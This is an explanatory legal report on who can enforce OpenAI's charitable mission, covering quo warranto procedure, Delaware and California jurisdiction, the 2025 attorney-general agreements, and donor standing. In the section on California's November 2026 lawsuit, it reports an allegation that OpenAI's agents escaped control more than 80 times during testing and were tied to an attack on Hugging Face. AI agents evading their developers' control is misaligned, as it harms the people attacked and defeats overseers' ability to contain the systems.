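1. The applicant prepares a complaint, a statement of facts and a legal argument, and serves them on the proposed defendant. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 1*, from the California Code of Regulations, the applicant must file the application with the attorney general within five days of serving it.
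2. The defendant may explain why the attorney general should refuse. Neither side can demand documents from the other at this stage, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Quo Warranto*.
3. The attorney general decides. A successful applicant has 10 days to provide a $500 undertaking, a kind of bond, and must cover the costs of the case under section 6 of the same regulations.
4. The relator files the suit and, under section 9 of the regulations, sends the attorney general a copy of every document in it.

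The relator pays for the case but does not control it. Under section 8 of the regulations, the attorney general may take over the suit or dismiss it at any stage. The California Court of Appeal confirmed in *People ex rel. Conway v. San Quentin Prison Officials* that the attorney general may dismiss a quo warranto case even if the relator objects. Under section 11, a relator who loses cannot appeal without the attorney general's approval.

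A personal interest in the outcome can count against someone applying for relator status. When California's attorney general refused Musk that status in April 2025, the office wrote that a relator generally has no personal stake in the relief, according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). Article III requires plaintiffs in federal court to have a personal stake, so a business loss that helps a plaintiff there could hurt an application for relator status.

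### A Delaware charity with assets in California

For a charity like OpenAI's, whether California's attorney general may act is a separate question from which state's law governs the board's conduct.

California's attorney general almost certainly has the authority to act, because the state's charity supervision statute covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold property there, as the *Petition for Attorney General Action* notes. In its May 2025 letter to the attorney general, OpenAI declined to argue about the scope of that authority or whether California or Delaware law applies. It said there was no point in addressing those questions while it was cooperating with both states' attorneys general. This left OpenAI free to raise them later.

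Which state's law applies is a harder question. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs a corporation's internal matters, so that directors do not face conflicting duties in different states. The petitioners accept that Delaware law covers matters such as bylaws and board meetings, but they argue that California law governs the charitable trust over OpenAI's assets because OpenAI built up those assets while working in California.

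Their main authority is *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), in which California's Court of Appeal recognized an exception to the doctrine where another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. But *Lidow* was an employment case, in which the chief executive of a Delaware company based in California said it had forced him out for raising concerns about possible illegal conduct. The court allowed him to rely on California law. The public interest in protecting charitable assets is at least as strong, but a court would have to extend *Lidow*'s reasoning to a new kind of dispute.

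OpenAI's internal affairs would also be difficult to separate from its charitable assets. If the Foundation's board voted to give up its power to appoint the PBC's directors, the vote would be an internal decision governed by Delaware law, but it would also dispose of what Not For Private Gain considers the charity's most important asset. The choice between the two states' laws would not matter where they agree, as they do in forbidding a board to abandon its charity's purpose.

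The choice could matter a great deal to a private plaintiff. If the Foundation's treasurer sued the board, section 5142 would seem to help, because it allows officers to sue, while *Wier* would support dismissal. But section 5142 is part of a law written for nonprofits organized in California, so the treasurer would first have to persuade a court that it applies to a Delaware charity.

The Delaware and California attorneys general can act at the same time. They coordinated their reviews of OpenAI's restructuring, but an agreement with one does not generally bind the other. If California sued to stop a transaction that Delaware had approved, OpenAI could not rely on Delaware's approval alone.

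Attorneys general in other states have a weaker claim. Delaware's attorney general once sued over a trust created by Alfred du Pont's will and administered in Florida. Nakamura's *Delaware v. Florida First National Bank of Jacksonville* recounts Delaware's argument that it could enforce the trust because its residents were among the main beneficiaries. The trustees contested that. If having residents who benefit were enough, every state's attorney general could sue OpenAI, since its charity is supposed to benefit everyone.

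### Can anyone force an attorney general to sue?

In practice, a court will not force an attorney general to sue. A court can order an official to perform a duty that leaves no room for choice, but whether to sue is a matter of judgment. In *City of Campbell v. Mosk* (1961), California's Court of Appeal held that it would not overturn a refusal of permission to sue in quo warranto unless the attorney general had abused that discretion in an extreme and indefensible way. The California Attorney General's Office tells applicants that a court will "rarely if ever" disturb its decision. Musk's lawyers said they were considering a challenge to the April 2025 refusal, according to MLex's *Musk may seek state judicial review of California AG's choice* (2025), but the challenge would have faced this standard.

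Political pressure is more realistic. Critics can petition an attorney general, as the nonprofits and labor leaders did, and voters in Delaware and California can elect a different one. But most of the people OpenAI is supposed to benefit cannot vote in either state.

An attorney general's refusal does not usually stop someone who has a separate right to sue. The plaintiffs in *Holt* sued without relator status after such a refusal, and the Supreme Court of California let them proceed as trustees. OpenAI has argued that Musk's challenge to its restructuring would "usurp" the authority of the two attorneys general, according to MLex's *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states' authority over for-profit transition*. A judge might well hesitate to undo a transaction that both offices had reviewed for a year. But section 5142 gives the attorney general only notice of other people's suits and a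 chance to intervene, not a general veto.

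## What the attorneys general of California and Delaware did about OpenAI

Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, spent more than a year reviewing OpenAI's plans to restructure. Neither took OpenAI to court over them. In October 2025 both agreed not to object to the final plan, on conditions that OpenAI accepted. Bonta did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but under laws that apply to any business.

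### Early complaints and Delaware's review

The consumer group Public Citizen was an early critic. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, which followed up earlier complaints, says that OpenAI's nonprofit and its subsidiaries had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. That month the nonprofit's board fired Altman, then reversed itself after nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with him.

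Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office's investigation had lasted a year and a half, so it seems to have started in the spring of 2024. Jennings opened Delaware's review on October 9, 2024, after news broke that OpenAI planned to turn its nonprofit into a PBC.

Jennings hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. The price was probably the hardest part of the deal for a state law office to judge, because the value of the nonprofit's right to profits above the investors' caps depended on how much money AGI would make. Without Moelis, Jennings would have had to rely heavily on OpenAI's estimates. Delaware's announcement doesn't include Moelis's figures, so outsiders cannot check them.

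OpenAI set out its first plan in December 2024. A PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The attorneys general would have lost nearly all their oversight of the business, as Not For Private Gain later pointed out. They supervise charities, and the charity would no longer have controlled the company developing AGI.

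### The petition and the open letter

The nonprofits and labor leaders who petitioned Bonta on April 9, 2025 wanted OpenAI's charitable assets moved to independent charities. LAist reported that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California groups, made a similar demand and cited Blue Cross of California as a precedent. Blue Cross, a health insurer, endowed two independent foundations with about $3 billion after it became a for-profit company in the 1990s. But Blue Cross needed a state regulator's approval, whereas Bonta would have had to go to court to force OpenAI to do the same.

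Not For Private Gain wrote to both attorneys general on April 17, asking them to make OpenAI explain how its December plan served its mission and to keep the nonprofit in control. At the time, the two attorneys general, both elected officials, could act if OpenAI's leaders neglected the public. Not For Private Gain argued that under the plan, only the PBC's stockholders could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and they would have a strong financial reason to push for profit.

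On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI also mentions talks with civic leaders. The outside campaign probably helped, since the announcement came less than four weeks after the petition.

### Why California refused to join Musk's suit

Musk tried to bring California into his lawsuit against OpenAI by naming Bonta in it. Bonta asked the federal judge to dismiss the claims involving him, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). He relied partly on the Eleventh Amendment, which generally protects states from being sued in federal court without their consent.

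Musk also asked to sue as a relator, but Bonta's office refused in April 2025, saying that relators generally have no personal stake. Musk clearly had one, since his company xAI competes with OpenAI and had raised more than $12 billion, and he had tried to take over OpenAI in February. If Bonta had agreed, Musk would have been suing in California's name, and the suit could have crippled his competitor.

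Bonta continued his own investigation for another six months after the refusal, which was not a finding in OpenAI's favor. He kept control over what the state would ask of OpenAI, and Musk continued suing in his own name.

### The agreements of October 2025

On September 5, 2025, Bonta and Jennings sent OpenAI's board a joint letter about how its products affect users, especially children, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself, had recently sued the company. In a passage quoted in *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the attorneys general wrote that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it. The two officials with the clearest right to sue over the mission had thus told OpenAI that unsafe deployment could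 violate it, though a judge would not have to accept their reading.

OpenAI gave California formal notice of the final plan on October 10 and 13. Bonta's office and OpenAI then agreed to the MOU, dated October 27, and Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. A comparison by Not For Private Gain (2026) shows that nearly all of the conditions in the two documents match. One exception is California's requirement that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state.

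The documents differ more in form. The MOU is a contract, so Bonta could sue OpenAI's nonprofit for breaking it. Delaware's statement is a decision by Jennings that depends on commitments from OpenAI. If OpenAI broke a commitment, Jennings would probably rely more on charity law and argue that the nonprofit's directors had failed in their duties.

Bonta and the nonprofit are the only parties to the MOU, although many of its terms concern what the PBC will do. If the PBC failed to publish a report that the MOU requires, Bonta's contract claim would most naturally be against the nonprofit, for not using its control to make the PBC comply.

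The MOU sets no fines for a breach. A court would most likely order OpenAI to do what it had promised. Bonta has a stronger option if OpenAI misled his office during the review. He promised not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts, so he could argue that the promise no longer held and challenge the restructuring itself. Persuading a judge to reverse the deal would still be difficult.

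### What the conditions require

| Condition | Where it binds OpenAI | Who could enforce it | Likely result of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Foundation appoints and can remove the PBC's directors | Both agreements and the PBC's stock terms | The attorneys general; the Foundation | A court restores the Foundation's power |
| The PBC has the same mission as the Foundation | Both agreements and the PBC's certificate | The attorneys general; the Foundation | A court blocks or cancels the change |
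| Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions | Both agreements and the PBC's certificate | The attorneys general; possibly stockholders | A court blocks the decision, or the Foundation removes directors |
| The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Both agreements and a contract between the Foundation and the PBC | The attorneys general; the Foundation | A court stops the release |
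| The Foundation gives notice of major changes | Both agreements | The attorneys general | A court delays the change |
| OpenAI publishes reports and meets officials | Both agreements | The attorneys general | A court orders the report or meeting |

Only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors, but other stockholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote. They cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for it. That percentage would fall if OpenAI issued more stock and diluted the Foundation's stake. The Foundation's board can also give up the special stock that lets the Foundation appoint directors.

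The PBC cannot change its mission without the Foundation's written approval. The promise about the Foundation's own mission is weaker. Under the MOU, that mission stays the same "as of the Recapitalization", which seems to fix it on the day of the deal but not afterwards. If the Foundation later wanted a looser mission, Bonta might have to rely on charity law, which would still tie the Foundation's existing assets to the old purpose.

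**Safety and security.** The mission-only rule does not cover every decision that affects safety. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying. If OpenAI lobbied against a law requiring safety tests, its directors could argue that this was a business matter on which they could consider profit.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair cannot be a PBC director but may attend the PBC board's meetings.

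The committee's right to approve the PBC's safety decisions depends on a separate contract between the Foundation and the PBC. If the PBC released a model over the committee's objection, the Foundation could sue under that contract, but it would probably hesitate because nearly all of its directors also run the PBC. Bonta or Jennings could then argue that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties by failing to sue. OpenAI had to send Bonta the contract but has not published it.

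The Foundation must give California Attorney General Rob Bonta at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the public benefit corporation, a loss of its power to appoint directors, or a move out of California. The notice does not count until it is complete, and Bonta can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. He cannot veto the change. If he objected to a sale, he would have about three weeks to persuade OpenAI to drop it or to ask a court for an injunction.

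**Monitoring.** The PBC must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law does not require of PBCs. Its senior staff must be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. The MOU does not specify what the public report must contain, so OpenAI could comply with a report that mostly describes its successes.

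### Could anyone else enforce the MOU?

An outsider who sued to enforce the MOU would probably fail, because the MOU applies only to its parties and the public is not one of them. But California sometimes lets outsiders enforce a contract made for their benefit. Under *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), they must show that benefiting them was a motivating purpose of the contract, and that letting them sue is consistent with the contract's aims and the parties' reasonable expectations.

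The Supreme Court of California rejected a similar claim in *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974). Several companies had taken federal money under contracts to train and hire unemployed people in East Los Angeles, then failed to provide the jobs. Residents who would have qualified for those jobs sued. The court held that they could not enforce the contracts, because the government's aim was to improve the neighborhood as a whole and not to give individual residents a right to damages. OpenAI's MOU is supposed to benefit a much larger and less clearly defined group.

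Outsiders can still ask an attorney general to act. In May 2026 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition urged Bonta to revisit the deal (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). It wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments. Coalition member Orson Aguilar said the Musk trial had produced growing evidence that OpenAI withheld important facts from Bonta. If that were true, it could release Bonta from his promise not to object, but he would still decide whether to object.

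### Did the attorneys general get enough?

Critics say OpenAI is now less bound to its mission than it was from 2019 to 2025. Under the old structure, the mission came before profit in every decision, and the nonprofit controlled the management of the business. The nonprofit was also supposed to govern any AGI that OpenAI built, and Microsoft, a major investor, had no rights to AGI technology. Not For Private Gain says all of this is gone except on safety and security, where the mission still comes first and the Foundation keeps some control. The Foundation's warrant, which pays out only if the PBC's shares rise sharply, could also give its directors a reason to favor speed over caution.

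Bonta and Jennings can reply that they stopped a much worse plan without a trial. The December 2024 proposal would have left the nonprofit with only a minority stockholder's powers over the company. They also obtained terms that a court might never have ordered, such as regular meetings and a committee chair who does not sit on the PBC's board. Even Not For Private Gain calls the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal. One of its signatories, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, called the loss of exclusive control over AGI "poignant" but considered the concessions a significant win, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* (2025).

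The two sides disagree largely because the critics compare the deal with the structure OpenAI already had, while the officials compare it with the one OpenAI wanted. The critics' comparison is fairer if Bonta and Jennings could have kept the old structure in place by going to court. The attorneys general had a good chance of blocking the December plan, because it gave up the nonprofit's control over AGI. They would have had a harder case against the final plan, under which the nonprofit still appoints the PBC's board. The drawback of settling is that no court has ruled on what OpenAI's mission requires, so the next dispute will start with the same uncertainty.

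### The first year under the agreements

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review found OpenAI potentially in breach of three conditions. It questioned whether OpenAI had put safety first before the Hugging Face break-in, whether the Foundation had enough staff to oversee the PBC, and whether most of the PBC's directors were really independent. These findings do not prove a breach. The agreement on staff and resources is secret, and the PBC's board itself decides which directors count as independent.

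OpenAI did meet the condition that a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. EyesOnOpenAI's *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, since the other nine directors still sit on both boards. The report also criticizes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the MOU. Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. The MOU requires OpenAI to have a conflict of interest policy, but OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the deal complied with it.

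Neither attorney general has announced a change to the conditions or a lawsuit to enforce them. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no event that would have triggered the 21-day notice. OpenAI's planned stock market listing could be the first such event if it weakens the Foundation's special stock.

### California's lawsuit of November 2026

Bonta had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in by early September 2026. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), he said he was watching whether the AI industry complied with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law, a list that does not include charity law.

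On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in the Superior Court in San Francisco. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. The complaint calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

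The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and a public nuisance law, which covers harms that affect a whole community or a large number of people. Neither law is about charities, and the complaint's opening summary does not mention the MOU or OpenAI's charitable mission. Bonta could still raise them, because a business practice can count as unfair competition if it breaks another law, which could include charity law.

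The facts in the complaint would also support a case about the mission. Bonta blames the attack on a culture that put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If the PBC's directors made safety decisions on that basis, they broke the rule that they may consider only the mission in those decisions. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI had promised in the MOU to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations.

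Bonta had practical reasons to lead with other claims. To prove deception, he can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did. A breach of the mission-only rule would be harder to prove, because it depends on what the directors had in mind. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation, while the MOU provides for none. Bonta can also use both laws directly against the PBC, which ran the tests but is not a party to the MOU.

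These claims do not depend on OpenAI having a charitable mission. Bonta could bring the same kind of case against Anthropic or Google, and other states have used similar laws against OpenAI (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). A win for California could force OpenAI to test its models more safely without the court deciding what OpenAI's mission requires. Any penalty the Foundation itself had to pay would come out of money meant for charity.

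The lawsuit does not prevent Bonta from bringing a later case about the mission, because he reserved all of his rights in the MOU. It could also help him build that case. If the lawsuit survives OpenAI's early attempts to have it dismissed, he can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath, and may learn what the Safety and Security Committee knew before the attack.

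## Donors and founders as plaintiffs

If no attorney general sues over OpenAI's mission, the charity's donors and founders are the people most likely to want to. Traditionally, neither group can, because a gift belongs to the charity once the donor has handed it over. But courts and legislatures have made exceptions, and whether a donor can sue now often depends on the wording of the gift letter.

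### The traditional rule

In 1986 the Carl J. Herzog Foundation agreed by letter to match up to $250,000 that the University of Bridgeport, in Connecticut, raised for scholarships for disadvantaged students in medical fields. The foundation had paid in full by 1988, and the university spent the grants on nursing students. The university closed its nursing school in June 1991. The foundation learned of the closure five months later, and came to believe that the university had mixed the money with its general funds and spent it on other things. The foundation asked a court to make the university account for the money and restore the fund, or else transfer the fund to another local foundation.

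In *Carl J. Herzog Foundation, Inc. v. University of Bridgeport* (Norcott, 1997), Connecticut's Supreme Court applied the common-law rule that a donor who has completed a gift cannot sue to enforce its terms unless the donor expressly kept an interest in the property, such as a right to get it back. The court therefore ended the case without deciding whether the university had misused the foundation's gift. The university still had to honor the restriction on the gift, but only the attorney general could enforce it.

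The foundation argued that Connecticut had changed this rule with a statute that let a charity drop a restriction if the donor agreed in writing. A lower appeals court had found it odd to require a donor's consent and then bar the donor from suing when the charity did not ask for it. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Connecticut had copied the statute from a model act whose drafters wrote that the donor "has no right to enforce the restriction". The drafters wanted to protect donors' tax deductions, which depend on giving up "dominion and control" over the gift. They also wanted to free colleges from outdated restrictions, and the court thought lawsuits by donors would defeat that aim.

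The tax argument is awkward because *Herzog* lets a donor sue if the donor kept a right to take the money back, and that right threatens the tax deduction more than a right to make the charity keep its word. Justice McDonald objected in dissent that a university could now double-cross a donor "with impunity unless an elected attorney general does something about it".

### Creating a trust

The traditional rule also barred settlors, the people who create trusts, from suing to enforce charitable trusts. Many states have since adopted the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that lets them sue. Section 405(c) appears in the District of Columbia's *Charitable purposes; enforcement*, which lets the settlor, "among others", bring a case to enforce the trust. The settlor does not need to have reserved any rights.

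The difficulty is proving that there was a trust. The donor must have clearly intended to create one, provided property for it and given it a charitable purpose. A check made out to a nonprofit corporation does not normally create a trust. Most gifts to charities do not create one either, according to *Protecting Donor Intent*, a survey of state laws by Philanthropy Roundtable, which campaigns for donors' rights.

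A settlor's right to sue may also end with the settlor, which is a serious limit for a mission that may take decades. In *Stone v. Washington Regional Medical Center* (2017), as described by Philanthropy Roundtable, donors had given an Arkansas city land for a hospital, and their heirs sued after some of it was used for road works. The Arkansas Supreme Court agreed that the gift had created a charitable trust but dismissed the heirs' suit because only settlors could sue. Michigan's statute likewise makes the right "personal to the settlor", according to Greenleaf Trust's *Trustee has Standing to Enforce Charitable Trust*.

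### Suing simply as a donor

New York lets a donor sue over a restricted gift even if the gift did not create a trust. The leading case is *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (Ellerin, 2001).

R. Brinkley Smithers, a recovered alcoholic, promised a Manhattan hospital $10 million in 1971 for an alcoholism treatment center. The hospital spent $1 million of it on a building where patients could recover away from the wards. By 1978 Smithers thought the hospital was breaking the agreement, and he stopped paying after giving slightly more than half of the money. The hospital's president spent two years persuading him to complete the gift. Smithers did so in 1983, with a letter limiting how the hospital could use the money, and the president countersigned it.

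Smithers died in 1994. The next year the hospital announced that it would sell the building and move the patients into a ward. His widow, Adele Smithers, demanded to see the accounts, and the hospital disclosed that it had been moving money from the center's endowment into its general fund. The attorney general got the hospital to return nearly $5 million. But in 1998 he agreed that the hospital could sell the building and put only $1 million of the proceeds back into the gift fund. Adele Smithers then sued on behalf of her husband's estate.

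The appeals court let the widow proceed. Justice Ellerin reasoned that New York's courts had never turned away a donor trying to enforce a gift, and that someone with no money to gain was unlikely to sue without a real concern. The facts also showed why the attorney general needed help, since he had learned of the missing money from the widow's accountants. While the appeal was pending, he negotiated a second deal that put all the net proceeds of the sale toward the gift's purposes. The hospital eventually agreed to pay nearly $6 million to another nonprofit that would oversee a separate treatment center, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

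To sue, a donor in New York therefore needs a stated restriction and a breach of it. Smithers had reserved a veto over staff and project plans, which helped his estate's case, but Ellerin did not require such a right. Being related to a donor is not enough. In *Rettek v. Ellis Hospital Ex Rel. Ellis Hospital*, a federal appeals court ruled against a relative of the donors because she did not legally represent their estates.

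Kansas, Iowa and North Carolina give donors a similar right by statute. In Kansas, a donor can sue even if the gift agreement does not reserve that right, but cannot collect damages, according to the Kansas Legislature (2023).

### Conditional gifts

A donor can also require a charity to give up a gift if it breaks the terms. In 2000 the L.B. Research and Education Foundation gave $1 million to the UCLA Foundation, a charity that supports the University of California, Los Angeles, for a professorship in heart and chest surgery. The signed agreement required the professor to be a surgeon with a strong research record and entitled the donor to yearly accounts. If UCLA broke the terms, the money was to go to the medical school at the University of California, San Francisco, for a similar post.

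The donor sued in 2003, alleging that UCLA had chosen an unqualified professor despite objections from the donor and the attorney general. UCLA replied that the gift was a charitable trust, which only the attorney general could enforce. California's Court of Appeal rejected this defense in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (Vogel, 2005).

The test is what the donor meant to happen if the recipient misused the money. If the money was to return to the donor or pass to someone else, the gift is conditional and the donor can sue over the agreement. If the donor meant only to impose a duty on the recipient, the gift is a trust. Courts prefer to find a trust when the wording is unclear, because forfeiture is harsh. The San Francisco clause was enough to show a condition, even though the money would have stayed within the University of California.

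Justice Vogel added that the donor could have sued even if the gift had been a trust, because the attorney general's power to enforce charitable trusts is not exclusive. This point could be far more useful to donors, since few of them write a transfer clause, but it is less secure. A later court could treat it as unnecessary to the decision. It is also in tension with *Marin Hospital District v. State Department of Health* (1979), an earlier California case cited in *Herzog*, which held that a charity's duty to use gifts for their intended purpose does not by itself entitle donors to sue. And the donor's case had not gone to trial, so Vogel had to read any ambiguity in the agreement in the donor's favor.

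Forfeiture conditions work best for endowments. UCLA was supposed to keep the $1 million invested, so the money would still be there to transfer if it broke the condition. An AI developer could spend the same sum on computing power within days and have nothing left to forfeit.

### Which routes are open in Delaware and California

Under the Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions*, a settlor can sue to enforce a charitable trust and can also name others to enforce it, including people not yet born. A donor could name a university department or a future grandchild, for example. This avoids the problem the Arkansas heirs faced.

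No such statute lets donors to a Delaware nonprofit corporation sue, and *Wier* describes the attorney general's power as exclusive. Delaware's Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act requires charities to respect the restrictions in a gift and lets them drop a restriction if the donor consents, but it does not give the donor a right to sue. A Delaware court could reject the argument that the consent provision implies such a right, for the reasons in *Herzog*, which relied partly on *Wier*. Someone who gave OpenAI's nonprofit a restricted gift would therefore probably lose in Delaware unless the gift created a trust or reserved a right to enforce it.

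Donors or their relatives can gain standing to sue by sitting on the charity's board. Around 1960 Marie Robertson, a grocery heiress, gave stock worth about $35 million to train Princeton University students for public service. The gift was held by a foundation, a nonprofit corporation formed under Delaware law. Her family sued Princeton in 2002 for spending the money on other things, and a New Jersey court let them proceed because some of them were trustees of the foundation. Princeton settled for nearly $100 million, according to Philanthropy Roundtable.

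California has not adopted the Uniform Trust Code, so settlors there have no equivalent statute, but *L.B. Research* lets a donor enforce a conditional gift. Section 5142 also lets people with a contractual or reversionary interest sue, at least for charities organized in California. A donor to a Delaware charity could probably choose California law in the gift agreement, because the agreement is a contract with an outsider and not part of the corporation's internal affairs.

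McLaughlin (2025), in *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts in the 21st Century*, finds that courts and legislatures are increasingly letting donors sue, but so haphazardly that the same gift can fall under different rules for arbitrary reasons. For example, a donor's right to sue is clearer in Delaware if the donor writes "in trust" and clearer in California if the donor writes "or the money goes to Stanford."

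### Settlors, donors and founders

The law distinguishes founders from donors by what they gave and on what terms, though people often use both words for anyone who helped start a charity.

| Person | What they gave | Can they sue in Delaware? | Can they sue in California? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settlor of a charitable trust | Property to be held in trust for a charitable purpose | Yes, by statute | Probably, under *L.B. Research* |
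| Donor of a restricted gift | Money on stated conditions | Probably not, without a trust or a reserved right | Yes, if a breach sends the money elsewhere; otherwise uncertain |
| Donor of an unrestricted gift | Money for the charity's general purposes | No | Probably not |
| Founder who gave no money | Ideas, work or reputation | No | No |

A plaintiff can be both a founder and a donor. Musk was both, but his claim for breach of charitable trust depended on his donations.

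*Marin Hospital District* is a strong reason to doubt that donors of unrestricted gifts count as settlors in California. The argument that they do relies on *Queen of Angels*, under which a charity's purpose clause places a trust on everything it owns, including gifts with no conditions. If the argument worked, anyone who had given OpenAI's nonprofit $20 could challenge its restructuring.

Colorado's Court of Appeals rejected a similar claim in *Herbst v. University of Colorado Foundation* (2022), which Philanthropy Roundtable also describes. A donor alleged that the foundation had overpaid its investment advisers and lost more than $1 billion in potential earnings. The court held that being a donor gave him no special status, and it did not think that having created academic programs at the university helped his case either.

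*Herbst* counts against founders who contributed only their work. Old cases allow a charity's founder to sue, but by "founder" they generally mean the person who gave the property. Ellerin quoted a New Jersey case, *Mills v. Davison*, in which "the founder of the charity" could stop others from diverting property donated to it. A scientist who left a well-paid job to start an AI nonprofit, and whose name attracted its first staff, would not be a founder in this sense. If she were still on the board, she could sue as a director.

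Belonging to the movement behind a charity is not enough to give a group the right to sue either. A regional group within Narcotics Anonymous sued the organization that holds the copyrights to the movement's publications in trust. A California court dismissed the case because the trust's settlor was the fellowship as a whole, according to the law firm Severson & Werson.

### A $10 million gift to an AI nonprofit

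Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a nonprofit AI developer, a Delaware corporation headquartered in San Francisco. The donor wants the money to pay for safety research, but two years later the nonprofit spends it on advertising a chatbot.

If both sides signed an agreement that the money was "only for safety research", the nonprofit has broken a binding restriction. The donor could sue in New York if New York law applied. In California, the donor would have to rely on Vogel's broader reasoning, because the agreement does not require the money to be returned or transferred after a breach. In Delaware, the donor would probably have to ask the attorney general to act.

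A few more sentences in the agreement would have put the donor in a much stronger position. It could say that the nonprofit holds the money in trust, which would make the donor a settlor under Delaware's statute. It could also name someone to enforce the trust after the donor's death, and expressly let the donor sue. After a breach, it could send any unspent money to another safety charity, which is probably safer for the tax deduction than returning it to the donor. To keep some money unspent, the donor could require a separate account and pay in installments. Smithers pressured his hospital for years, without needing a lawsuit, by withholding the rest of his gift.

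Even this agreement would cover only the donor's $10 million. To gain some influence over the mission as a whole, the donor would need a condition about the nonprofit itself, such as a promise to keep control of its AI business. If the nonprofit broke that promise, it would lose whatever remained of the gift. A nonprofit with billions at stake might willingly accept that loss.

Even if the donor signed nothing, an email could create a binding restriction if the donor sent the money after the nonprofit's chief executive wrote, "We will spend this only on safety research." Delaware's act on institutional funds accepts electronic records as evidence of a gift's terms, including a charity's own appeals for money. A promise over the phone would be much weaker. The model act's official comment, reprinted in the Colorado Code (2022), says that a charity deciding how much of an endowment to spend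 need not rely on what a donor said aloud.

The donor's own right to sue would be weaker than with a signed agreement. The email did not mention a trust or the consequences of a breach, so the donor would have to argue that the promise and the payment together made a contract. Some courts have required little more. In *Dunaway v. First Presbyterian Church of Wickenburg* (1968), Arizona's Supreme Court held that a church had impliedly promised to build a Sunday school building by accepting stock for one, and that the donors could enforce the promise. A vaguer email, such as "Your gift will help us make AI safe", would probably not be enough because it does not rule out other uses. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract a donor cannot stop a nonprofit from becoming a for-profit.

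The donor could have avoided most of these problems by replying with a one-page letter and waiting for a countersignature before sending the money. If the chief executive never intended to keep the promise, the donor might also sue for fraud. That claim would concern the deception, not the charity's mission, and *Herbst* does not rule out claims by donors who say a charity misled them into giving.

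The donor's position is worst if the money went through a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity such as Fidelity Charitable or Schwab Charitable. The donor takes the tax deduction when the money enters the account and later recommends where the sponsor should send it. But the sponsor legally owns the money, so a $10 million grant to the AI nonprofit comes from the sponsor. If the grant carries a restriction, the sponsor has a better claim than the donor to enforce it, but little reason to pay for a lawsuit.

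Donors have trouble suing even the sponsors of their own donor-advised funds. In *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable*, a donor challenged the sponsor's fees and choice of investments. A federal court held that he had no standing because he had given up control of the money, according to The Tax Adviser. The court said the result might differ if the sponsor had broken a specific promise. Malcolm and Emily Fairbairn, former hedge fund managers, had made that kind of claim against Fidelity Charitable, saying it broke promises about how it would sell stock they donated. The court let them sue, according to Nonprofit Issues' *Donors May Sue Fidelity Gift Fund For Dumping Stock After Donation*. They lost at trial. Even if they had won, the judgment would have been against the sponsor, so a similar case would not make the AI nonprofit return to safety research.

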